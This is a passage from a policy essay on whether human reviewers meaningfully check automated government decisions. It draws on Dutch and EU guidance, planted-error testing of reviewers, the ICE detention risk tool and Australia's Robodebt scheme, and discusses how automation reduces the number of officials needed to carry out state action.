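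The students could argue that looking at the gauges took attention away from the joystick, and officers could similarly argue that checking takes time. If each check takes ten minutes and 6% of flags are wrong, an officer will spend nearly 17 hours checking 100 flags to find six errors, or almost three hours per error. Finding an error is worth far more than that to a claimant who may miss their rent, so deference can be the wrong policy for the agency. It can still be rational for an officer whom the agency judges on the number of files closed.

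Average accuracy also doesn't show which claimants the system gets wrong. A system that is right 94% of the time overall may be wrong in half of the cases where the claimant shares a common surname with someone in the payroll records. An officer who relies on the overall figure will reasonably defer in every case, and so will repeatedly accept the system's errors about this group. To judge when to defer, the officer would need to know how accurate the system is for similar cases, and agencies seldom give their staff that figure.

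## How can an agency or a court tell real review from a rubber stamp?

To tell real review from a rubber stamp, an agency or a court has to find out whether officers can reach a different result from the software's, and whether they do so when the software is wrong. Staff instructions, screen designs and workload figures show whether officers can disagree, but someone has to test them on cases with a known right answer to see whether they catch the software's errors.

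### Five conditions an outsider can check

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published guidance on making human intervention meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that, under the guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

About two weeks later, the AP wrote to the Dutch tax administration, which was using more than 100 tools to select cases for closer attention. The administration said a person intervened in more than three-quarters of them. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the explanation attached to the letter, the AP did not accept this as proof. It told the administration to assess whether the intervention was meaningful and to send a plan for doing so by 1 December 2025.

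The AP considers intervention meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The reviewer needs all the relevant data, including anything the affected person can add, and a rough understanding of how the tool selects cases. The reviewer must also be able and willing to disagree with the tool. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders the review, the decision may still count as solely automated.

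The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adds that reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning that they actually try to prevent harm, and must not fear consequences for overriding the system.

The table summarizes this guidance as five conditions. Much of the suggested evidence is inferred from the guidance and adapted to the benefits case.

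| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Job descriptions; overrides that took effect | Supervisors block overrides, or the screen offers only "confirm" |
| Information beyond the score | The screen itself; a log of the records officers open | Officers confirm flags without opening the payroll record |
| Competence | Training materials; results on cases officers decide without the software | Officers can't say what would make a flag wrong |
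| Time | Cases per officer per day; time stamps | Officers have less time than a full check takes |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets, appraisals and rules on giving reasons | Only overrides need an explanation or slow an officer's figures |

An agency can meet some of these conditions in its formal rules but not in practice. Polish job centre clerks had a formal right to change the profiling tool's result, but according to the EDPS paper, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

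Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax office data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS paper says that in theory they had the power and understanding to override them. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review, which an investigator could not have learned from the job descriptions alone.

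Under the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and the organisation can't show from its records that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Reviewers will rarely have reason to disagree with a very accurate system, so an agency that uses one needs other evidence that they are paying attention.

### What 60 cases a day allow

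Time is the easiest condition to check because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose each officer closes 60 flagged claims in a seven-hour day, an average of seven minutes per claim with no breaks. If it takes ten minutes to open the payroll record, compare the names and dates and phone the employer, the officer can't have done this for every claim. Even if the officer spent only a minute on each of the other claims, at most 40 could have had the full check (40 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 420 minutes), so at least 20 claimants per officer went without one that day.

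A court can work out the average time available per claim from staffing figures, without asking officers what they were thinking. The average doesn't show which claims were rushed, but time stamps can help identify them. Someone whose claim took 40 seconds has a better argument than someone whose claim took 12 minutes. Passing this workload check proves much less than failing it, because an officer with half an hour per claim may still click "confirm" without reading anything.

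The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends capping reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during oversight work. It doesn't specify a cap, and no single number would suit every agency. An agency could set its own by timing full checks on a sample of claims.

Reviewers who are short of time have to choose what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the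 kinds of answers the system graded badly.

A benefits officer could do something similar by spending most of the day on claimants with common surnames. This would probably catch more errors. But if the law promises every claimant a review, the agency can't count the claims the officer skipped as reviewed.

### Planting errors in the queue

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant known errors in their normal work. Suppose a benefits agency plants 50 incorrect flags over several months. If officers reject 12 and confirm the other 38, their error detection rate is 24%.

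With only 50 cases, luck could have affected the result. A 95% confidence interval shows by how much. One common version, Wilson's, includes every true detection rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

|0.24 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 50)

If officers catch 12 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 24%, with a confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%. The agency can't tell whether its officers catch one in seven errors of this kind or more than one in three, but it can be fairly confident that they catch fewer than half. If they had caught 48 of 200, the rate would still be 24%, but the interval would narrow to about 19% to 30%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent. If three officers handled all 50, the true uncertainty is larger.

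An override rate doesn't show how many wrong flags officers miss, but the planted errors help to estimate this. Suppose that over the same months officers rejected 40 of 2,000 real flags, an override rate of 2%, and a follow-up found that 30 of those 40 really were wrong. If officers catch about 24% of wrong flags, as they did with the planted errors, there were probably about 125 wrong flags in total (30 ÷ 0.24). Officers would have missed about 95 of them, and those claimants would have lost payments by mistake. Given the interval around the 24% estimate, the number of claimants affected could be anywhere from about 50 to 180.

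This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An agency that plants only absurd errors, such as a claimant aged 140, will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones. It would do better to copy the kinds of mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal.

The agency also has to plant correct flags, because officers who rejected every flag would catch all 50 wrong ones. If officers reject 12 of 50 wrong flags and 11 of 50 correct ones, they are hardly telling the two apart.

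Planting different kinds of errors can also show what to fix. Suppose 25 of the wrong flags match the claimant to someone with the same name, and 25 use pay from the wrong month. If officers catch 11 of the identity errors but only one of the month errors, the month may be hard to find on the screen. Changing the screen would then probably help more than another course on automation bias.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting many errors can make reviewers look better than they are. In the example, the 50 planted errors raise the share of wrong flags from about 6% to 9%, which probably matters little. If only 10 of the 2,000 real flags were wrong, they would raise the share from 0.5% to about 3%, so the agency should spread the planted errors over a longer period.

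Airports already use a version of this test, which the EDPS paper suggests as a model. Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted them. It is meant both to keep screeners attentive and to measure their performance. A benefits agency could get both advantages, but it would be measuring the detection rate of officers who know that any case might be a test. It couldn't assume that the rate would hold if it stopped testing.

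Planted errors work only where someone can establish the right answer. An agency can plant a payroll record that it knows belongs to another person, but no one knows in advance whether a defendant will reoffend. For forecasts, an agency could plant miscalculated scores like those that Allegheny County's staff saw by accident, though this would test only whether reviewers notice faulty scores.

### Keeping the test from harming anyone

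The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when this doesn't affect individuals or make reviewers perform worse. In a benefits system, the safest planted case is a fictional claimant with a fictional payroll record. Copies of closed cases are more realistic, but they still contain personal data, so the agency should change the identifying details. It should never put a known error into a real claimant's file to see whether an officer notices.

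The software must recognise a planted case even though the officer can't. When the officer confirms it, the system should record the answer and take no further action, such as sending a letter, creating a debt or passing the name to a fraud unit. The agency must also keep these cases out of its statistics and the data it uses to retrain the model. It should test all this before going live, since a fictional claimant could share a name with a real one.

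Planted cases also take time from real claimants. At seven minutes each, 100 of them take nearly 12 hours, so the agency should reduce officers' quotas to match. It should tell officers that tests occur and, afterwards, what they missed. Using the results to discipline individuals would be a mistake, partly because an officer who sees five planted errors could easily miss four through bad luck. Discipline could also teach officers to reject flags to be safe.

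An agency that can't plant cases can recheck a random sample of finished ones. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example and recommends including different outcomes. But rechecking finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and it doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled. It also misses errors of omission unless the sample includes claims that the software never flagged. The AP advises the tax administration to compare its tools' selections with a random sample to see whether the tools pick some groups too often. The same sample would also show which cases the tools miss.

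Someone who isn't responsible for the number of cases closed has to run these tests. A few respondents to the draft Dutch guidance thought an organisation's data protection officer could help supervise human intervention internally (*Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025).

### What a court can do with the results

A detection rate of 24% doesn't prove that an officer made a mistake in a particular case. The claimant still has to show that the payroll record belongs to someone else, and if the file shows that, the claimant may not need the test results. The test results matter more in a dispute about whether the agency's procedure counts as human review. If the agency has to prove that it does, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, a court could reasonably ask why it made thousands of decisions without ever testing its reviewers.

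The results could also help in an American due process case. Courts weigh the risk of error under the *Mathews* test, and a record showing that reviewers miss three-quarters of planted errors is evidence of that risk. Nobody has to question an official to use the record.

Agencies may be reluctant to test their reviewers because claimants could use the results against them. If the law required testing, agencies could no longer protect themselves by not finding out how well reviewers catch errors. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the American memorandum M-25-21 sets a minimum detection rate, and the EDPS checklist says it isn't meant for formal compliance assessments.

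### Do the usual remedies work?

If officers fail the test, the agency can try several remedies that have some evidence behind them, though most of that evidence comes from outside government.

One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the software's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods, known as cognitive forcing, in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait or ask for it. These groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

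Choosing meals is very different from applying benefits law, and an officer with a backlog has more reason than a volunteer to rush the first judgement. In a fraud queue, an officer who knows that every case was flagged also knows the software's answer before starting. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims. That would take more staff time, but it could also reveal claims that the software should have flagged but didn't.

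Requirements to give written reasons are common but have been little tested. Green includes written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the practices that researchers should still evaluate. Officials using the Home Office's immigration tool need to give reasons only when they disagree with it. Requiring reasons for agreement too would make agreeing as much work as disagreeing, but officials could paste in the same sentence each time. A specific question, such as which payroll record the official opened and whose date of birth was on it, might work better because it would be harder to answer without looking, though this is unproven.

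Studies have found mixed results on whether explaining the software's output helps people judge it. The EDPS paper describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine-learning recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right.

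These findings are compatible if explanations help mainly when they make checking easier. An officer has nothing to check in "high risk based on income pattern", but can follow up "matched to a payroll record by surname and birth year" by comparing full dates of birth. An agency should therefore test whether its explanations help officers catch wrong outputs, since officers may like an explanation that makes them worse at finding errors.

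Two reviewers can still miss most errors. If each officer catches 24% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 42% (1 − 0.76 × 0.76). They will catch fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. The EDPS paper distinguishes sequential review from parallel review, in which neither officer knows the other's answer. Parallel review should keep their judgments more independent, but the paper reports no trial that compares the two. With the same number of staff, reviewing every claim twice would also cut the time for each review from seven minutes to three and a half.

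Reviewers may also lose interest if they never learn whether their work made a difference. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see what their corrections achieved. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with colleagues helped, but the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect. The study was very small and didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. Agencies could still try telling benefits officers how appeals against their decisions ended, since this would cost little.

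### Green's alternative: justify the system first

Green doubts that any of this can make human review work as the main safeguard. He accepts that better training and design may improve it, but training doesn't eliminate automation bias. He proposes institutional oversight instead, with the main check taking place before an agency adopts a system.

The agency would first have to show that it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. Green would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, the agency can automate most of the decision, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide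 alone. In other cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that plans to combine software and staff would then have to prove that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with members of the public to find problems cheaply, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the system. The agency should assume that human oversight will fail until there is evidence that it works. A planted-error test on fictional claims would suit this stage because no real payment depends on it. The agency would also have to monitor its staff after launch.

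Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it. The council discusses the report at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts can then examine whether the agency responded to the comments.

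Green's procedure would place responsibility on the people who choose the system, which training officers cannot do. It would also be expensive, because each system would need two rounds of experiments. That would strain a small municipality, and US federal agencies alone reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025. Green would apply the procedure only to uses whose stakes exceed some threshold, which gives agencies a reason to argue that their systems fall below it. Delaying the software would also lead to more mistakes if the existing manual process is less accurate.

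Public approval may also fail to protect the people most at risk. Benefits claimants are usually a minority, and a council could approve a harsh fraud model because most voters like it. Vendors and organised groups also have more time to comment than someone who is behind on rent. Green acknowledges that how to get robust public participation is still an open challenge.

Even willing participants may not learn enough from what an agency publishes. When de Troya and colleagues mapped the Dutch welfare tool Avola with eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, the group identified hazards that the city's algorithm register alone didn't reveal, including people wrongly losing access to benefits and being unable to contest the decision. Rotterdam's auditors found it unclear whom the local register was supposed to inform.

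Approval in advance also doesn't help a claimant whose payment stops because of someone else's payroll record. Even if a council has good reasons to approve a system with a 2% error rate, the people in that 2% will still need someone who can look at the record and restart the payment. Green doesn't propose removing that person. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS paper describes, proposes that agencies justify a system before using it and publish the results of testing their reviewers, while people keep the right to challenge the system's decisions in court.

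## Do review rules keep control over state action in many hands?

Human review can also limit power, because a government that needs many officials to agree can't act as quickly or as secretly as one that needs only software. Existing review rules provide only a weak limit. They let officials question how a rule applies to one person, but the people who run the system can change the rule for everyone, and can often waive or repeal the review requirement or dismiss the reviewer.

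### Why rulers have needed officials

Suppose a minister wants to stop benefits in a district that voted for the opposition. If the agency processes cases by hand, hundreds of officers would have to close the files. Some may refuse, others may work slowly or ask for the order in writing, and one may call a journalist. The minister may drop the plan because of this risk, in which case nobody outside the agency learns that the officers made a difference.

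Software that stops payments by itself removes most of these people from the process. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize power. Its summary points out that even dictators now rely on others, such as soldiers and civil servants. The paper focuses on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. A model that scores benefit claims is far less capable, but it may still reduce the number of officials whose cooperation a government needs in one area of its work.

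Much earlier, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how this was already happening in ordinary administration. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they argued that in some large public agencies the officials who used to decide individual cases had vanished, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. They thought computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but also asked what would happen to the discretionary power of the people who designed the systems. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later applied the argument to organisations that use data science.

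In the benefits agency, whoever sets the fraud model's cut-off now makes a choice that hundreds of officers once made. A law that requires a person to approve each stopped payment might give some of that power back to the officers, but only if there are enough reviewers and they can recognise an abuse and act on it.

### How the number of informed people affects exposure

In a simple model, an abuse is more likely to be exposed when more people understand it. Suppose each of the *n* people who understand it has a 5% chance of exposing it, for example by telling a court or a journalist, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

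The table gives the results for three groups. The last column instead assumes an even chance that the whole workforce is loyal to the minister, in which case nobody exposes anything. If it isn't, each person has a 10% chance of exposing something, which keeps the average at 5%.

| Who understands the abuse | Independent decisions | Shared loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 400 officials | Over 99.99% | 50% |
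| 3 system designers | 14% | 14% |
| 3 designers and 4 alert reviewers | 30% | 26% |

If each person decides independently whether to expose the secret, replacing 400 officials with three designers cuts the chance of exposure from near certainty to 14%. Adding four alert reviewers would raise it to about 30%, so the minister would still probably keep the secret. Exposure would become more likely than not only if at least 14 people were informed.

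Shared loyalty matters most in the large group. If all 400 officials belong to the minister's party or fear the same manager, they provide far less protection than 400 people with different loyalties. Shared loyalty matters little among the three designers, who were unlikely to expose the abuse anyway. The minister can do more damage by picking the reviewers. If each of the four reviewers had a 1% chance of speaking out, adding them to the designers would raise the chance of exposure only from 14% to 18%.

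People also influence each other, which makes exposure more likely. An officer who sees a colleague refuse an order may find it easier to refuse, and two officers who compare notes may realise that what looked like a mistake in one file is a policy. The model doesn't include these effects, and the 5% is invented, so only the comparison between groups is informative.

Refusal by a few officers slows the minister down only slightly. If 5% of the 400 officers refuse to stop payments, the other 380 can take over their files with about 5% more work each. A single disclosure, by contrast, could end the whole scheme, but only if a court, a legislature or the voters then act on it.

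### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, introduced software called the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and 2013. Koulish and Evans (2022), who studied its results, say it was meant to reduce detention by identifying people who were unlikely to abscond or endanger anyone. According to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an officer asked the person dozens of questions, which could take half an hour or more, and could then accept or override the software's recommendation. The software originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with possible release on bond, outright release, and referral to a supervisor (The Intercept, 2020).

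In 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment tool, a change Reuters reported in June 2018. In a statement quoted in Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant ‘Risk-Assessment System’ to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018), the Department of Homeland Security confirmed the change and said it wanted to align the tool with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. Civil liberties lawyers later alleged that ICE had already removed the bond recommendation in 2015, so that after the 2017 change the tool's only substantive recommendation was detention without bond. ICE had told reporters that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*.

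An officer still made every decision. The lawyers obtained figures for ICE's New York office and presented them in *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a class action in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Between January 2013 and early June 2017, the office released about 16% of the people it arrested and set bond for another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and set bond in four cases. Officers detained without bond 310 of the 322 people the tool rated as a low flight risk and a low danger, compared with 465 of 874 before the change.

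The software change alone can't explain this. The tool had rarely recommended release even before 2017. It did so in 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013, according to Defense One, and officers often overrode even those recommendations. So the New York office had probably been releasing many people without the tool's recommendation, and in mid-2017 it almost stopped doing so. That fits the lawyers' claim that the office had adopted a blanket policy, which officers then applied to each case.

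ICE denied that any such policy existed. It argued that its staff made the decisions, with a supervisor making the final one after using the tool. It also pointed out that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that neither fact explained why releases had fallen so sharply. ICE had also noted that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, but it didn't claim that their share had jumped in 2017. In a preliminary ruling, the judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed.

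The agency thus used its officers' involvement as a defence. Human review in New York was active by formal measures, but it did almost nothing for the people in detention. *Velesaca* suggests that a court should look at what happened to people as well as how often staff overruled the tool.

ICE had also changed the tool before 2017 in response to how staff used it. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the algorithm and its scoring rules after suing for them. They found that ICE had told supervisors they could override the tool based on existing local policy on detention and bond. ICE later changed the algorithm so that supervisors would override it less often, partly by raising some characteristics from low to moderate danger. It could then have reported closer agreement between staff and software, although it had achieved this by moving the software towards what staff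 were already doing.

### Exposure did not end the practice

Reuters reported the change within about a year, so secrecy does not explain why the practice continued. In March 2020, Hellerstein barred the New York office from using stricter release practices than it had used before June 2017. ICE asked him to modify the order, and he refused in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Velesaca v. Decker*. Later that year, an ICE official testified that the agency had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply, as the plaintiffs' lawyers reported in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

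The two sides settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider each person's circumstances, and its officers must record how they assessed each person. City Limits, a New York news site, reports that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released people in only 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice continued after the administration that began it had left office. Hellerstein ordered ICE to comply again in August 2025. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the order extends court monitoring by a day for each day ICE fails to comply.

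The exposure model estimates how likely the public is to learn of an abuse, not whether that knowledge stops it. In New York, officers still detained almost everyone after the public knew and a court had ruled. An office full of human decision-makers can carry out a blanket policy for years if its managers want one and few officers refuse.

### Robodebt: the rule above the case

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a similar problem, although its arithmetic was usually correct. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, but entitlement to benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

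Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The system would calculate an overpayment and, unless the person could produce old payslips, raise a debt.

An officer who checked this case could confirm that the tax record belonged to the right person and that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. But the rule itself was unlawful. An officer could correct the mistake only by refusing to apply the rule to that person and, logically, to everyone else in the same position. No case officer had that power, and the agency's targets encouraged officers to apply the rule.

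The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from frontline employees who had warned their managers. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took her concerns to the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued. The commission also found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be consistent with the law. Frontline staff could see that some debts were wrong, but most of them did not have this advice, which would have shown that the whole scheme was unlawful.

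Review by an independent tribunal didn't quickly end the use of averaging either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, decided in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, the department could lose one case and keep using the same method against other people. The scheme stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

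Journalists and claimants had been criticising the scheme publicly since around the end of 2016. As with the detention tool, the practice became public fairly soon but lasted for years. Australia lacked a quick way to turn objections about single debts into a binding decision about the method.

### Changes that no single reviewer would notice

Most review rules deal with decisions about individuals, but a government can affect many people at once by changing a cut-off, the score at which a model flags a case. Suppose a fraud model normally flags 50 claims a week in the opposition's district, and the minister's office quietly lowers the cut-off there so that it flags 100. If the agency spreads the flags evenly among 400 officers, each gets one extra flag from the district every eight weeks. Hundreds of officers take part, but none has any reason to suspect an abuse.

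In the exposure model, these officers don't count because they don't understand what is going on, so the number of informed people is still three, however many officers the law requires. Telling people about the change would help more. If the agency had to publish each new cut-off with the reason for it, and another 50 people understood what it meant, the chance of exposure would rise from 14% to 93% under the model's assumption of independence. Finland's requirement to record a system's rules and name the people responsible for them helps somewhat, since an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

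Someone who can see totals, such as the monthly number of flags in each district, could also notice the change, but would need to be able to report it outside the agency.

Several rules also leave out the bodies whose power most needs limiting. The American memoranda and Canada's directive exempt national security systems, and Britain requires only that an intelligence officer had an opportunity to intervene. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. Governments have reasons for secrecy, since publishing how a system identifies spies would help spies avoid it. But secrecy also means that few people are informed, and a wrong decision may put someone in prison rather than delay a payment. Inspectors with security clearance who don't report to the agency's head could reduce the problem without publishing anything.

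### Waiver, repeal and dismissal

The people a review rule is meant to restrain can often remove it. American agencies can waive their safeguards or decide that a system isn't high-impact, and a new president replaced the memorandum without a vote in Congress. Canada's cabinet committee can amend its own directive. A minister planning an abuse would presumably remove the rule first. Removing it may still serve as some warning if the government has to announce it. For example, a published waiver for one district's benefits system would give journalists a reason to ask questions.

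Reviewers also need protection from dismissal if they object. Suppose, in the model, that fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking out from 5% to 1%. If 400 informed officials decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks out is still 98%. With only three designers and four reviewers, that chance falls from 30% to 7%. Legal protection for the remaining staff therefore matters much more in an agency that has replaced most of its staff with software.

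The United States has been weakening that protection for some officials. In February 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, issued a final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of posts for career officials whose work influences policy. Once the president moves a post into the category, the agency can dismiss its holder without the usual procedures, and the holder can't appeal to the board that normally hears such disputes. OPM had estimated that about 50,000 posts would move, or roughly 2% of the federal workforce.

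The new category affects few reviewers of individual cases. An officer who confirms overpayment flags, for example, would probably keep the ordinary protections. But the category may affect many of the people whose objections would matter most. The officials most likely to lose protections include those who draft policy, some of whom may decide how an agency uses AI or whether a system counts as high-impact. They are also the people most likely to understand an abuse built into a rule or a cut-off.

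The administration defends the rule by arguing that career officials should not be able to obstruct an elected president's policies. This is a fair objection to relying on officials to refuse orders. An officer who delays payments to a group he dislikes, or ignores a new law that makes benefits more generous, also limits the government's power, and voters cannot remove him. Protecting officials who refuse unlawful orders is easier to defend than giving them a general right to resist, but officials often have to act before a court has said what is lawful, as the Robodebt staff did.

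### What human officials add, and what they don't

Even reviewers who never refuse an order can make an abuse easier to prove. The evidence in *Velesaca* came from records that showed both the tool's risk rating and the final decision for thousands of people. If software had detained everyone, lawyers could still have counted the detentions, but it would have been harder to show that officers used to release nearly half of the people rated as low risk. Lawyers also got testimony about the court order because there was an ICE official they could question, and the Royal Commission could call employees who remembered what they had been told.

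Staff who decide cases also keep the knowledge an agency needs to stop using a system. A benefits agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't easily switch off faulty software, because nobody is left to assess the claims. A minister may then keep an unlawful system running to avoid missing payments. A review rule helps preserve this knowledge if reviewers regularly assess complete files, but does little if they only confirm the system's flags.

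But human officials have also carried out many abuses. *Velesaca* is one example, and *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE's data, concludes that officers manipulated the risk tool by subjecting low-risk immigrants to blanket detention. The tool's early supporters had wanted software to restrain the officers, which was reasonable because a program that recommends release and records every refusal to follow it makes harsh officials more visible. The tool failed to restrain them partly because the agency could rewrite it. Dividing power among many officials protects people only if those officials are willing to use it on their behalf, and few may be willing to do so for an unpopular minority.

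Reviewers can also protect the people above them from blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over it, which protects the system and its builders. The USS John McCain's captain and the Detroit investigators were in roughly this position.

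A benefits officer who has confirmed 60 flags a day for two years has signed thousands of decisions. If the rule behind them turns out to be unlawful, the minister can say that a trained official approved each one. The officer also has a new reason to keep quiet, because exposing the scheme means admitting to having taken part in it. A nominal review requirement could therefore make informed people less likely to speak out. Some officers might instead object early, before they have signed too many decisions. None of the experiments or field records described so far shows which reaction is more common.

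Whether reviewers share power or only take the blame depends largely on whether they could have stopped the decision. An agency could make the difference clear by recording who set the rule and the cut-off, and which officer applied them. The officer would then be responsible for reading the payroll record correctly, and the person who chose the cut-off for that choice.

### Policy, statute or court?

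A review requirement can come from executive policy, a statute or a court ruling. These sources differ in who can remove the requirement and who can enforce it.

| Basis | Who can remove it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The government that issued it | Mostly the same government |
| Statute | A majority in the legislature | Courts and regulators, if people have a right to complain or sue |
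| Court ruling based on a statute | A higher court, or a legislature that changes the law | The court, if someone brings a case and the agency obeys |
| Court ruling based on a constitution | A later ruling or a constitutional amendment | The same |

Executive policy is the quickest kind of rule to write and update, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. It can make a well-meaning agency more careful, but it does little to limit a government that wants to misuse its power, because that government can withdraw it.

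Statutes last longer, although not always by much. New York amended its law within months, and the British Parliament replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with an ordinary act. The GDPR is harder to change because the member states and the European Parliament both have to agree. A minister in one EU country can't remove Article 22, but can ask the national parliament to authorise more automated decisions under it.

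A court can look beyond the individual case, which most reviewers cannot do. In *Velesaca*, the law barred judges from reviewing ICE's discretionary decision about any one person. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York could still examine the policy, because federal law required a decision based on each person's circumstances and the figures showed that ICE was probably not making one. The court also held that appeals to an immigration judge were unlikely to be an adequate remedy, since they came after weeks or months in detention and could not end the policy. The French and European rulings against self-revising software also reach beyond individual cases, because they rule out a type of system before it is used on anyone.

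But courts are slow and depend on others. In *Velesaca*, Judge Hellerstein was still ordering ICE to comply more than five years after the lawyers sued, and the lawyers had first needed a separate lawsuit to get the data. Congress had also restricted the orders that lower courts could make for whole groups of immigrants, so his injunction only required ICE to follow existing law.

A government can also try to change which cases need a decision. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the Department of Homeland Security told ICE staff in July 2025 that detention was mandatory for anyone facing deportation who had entered the country without inspection, even decades earlier. Officers have no release decision to make for the people this covers, even if a statute or settlement describes that decision in detail. The Texas Observer reported that a federal judge in California ruled against the policy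 later that year, and that a man with an American wife and children left detention about a month afterwards.
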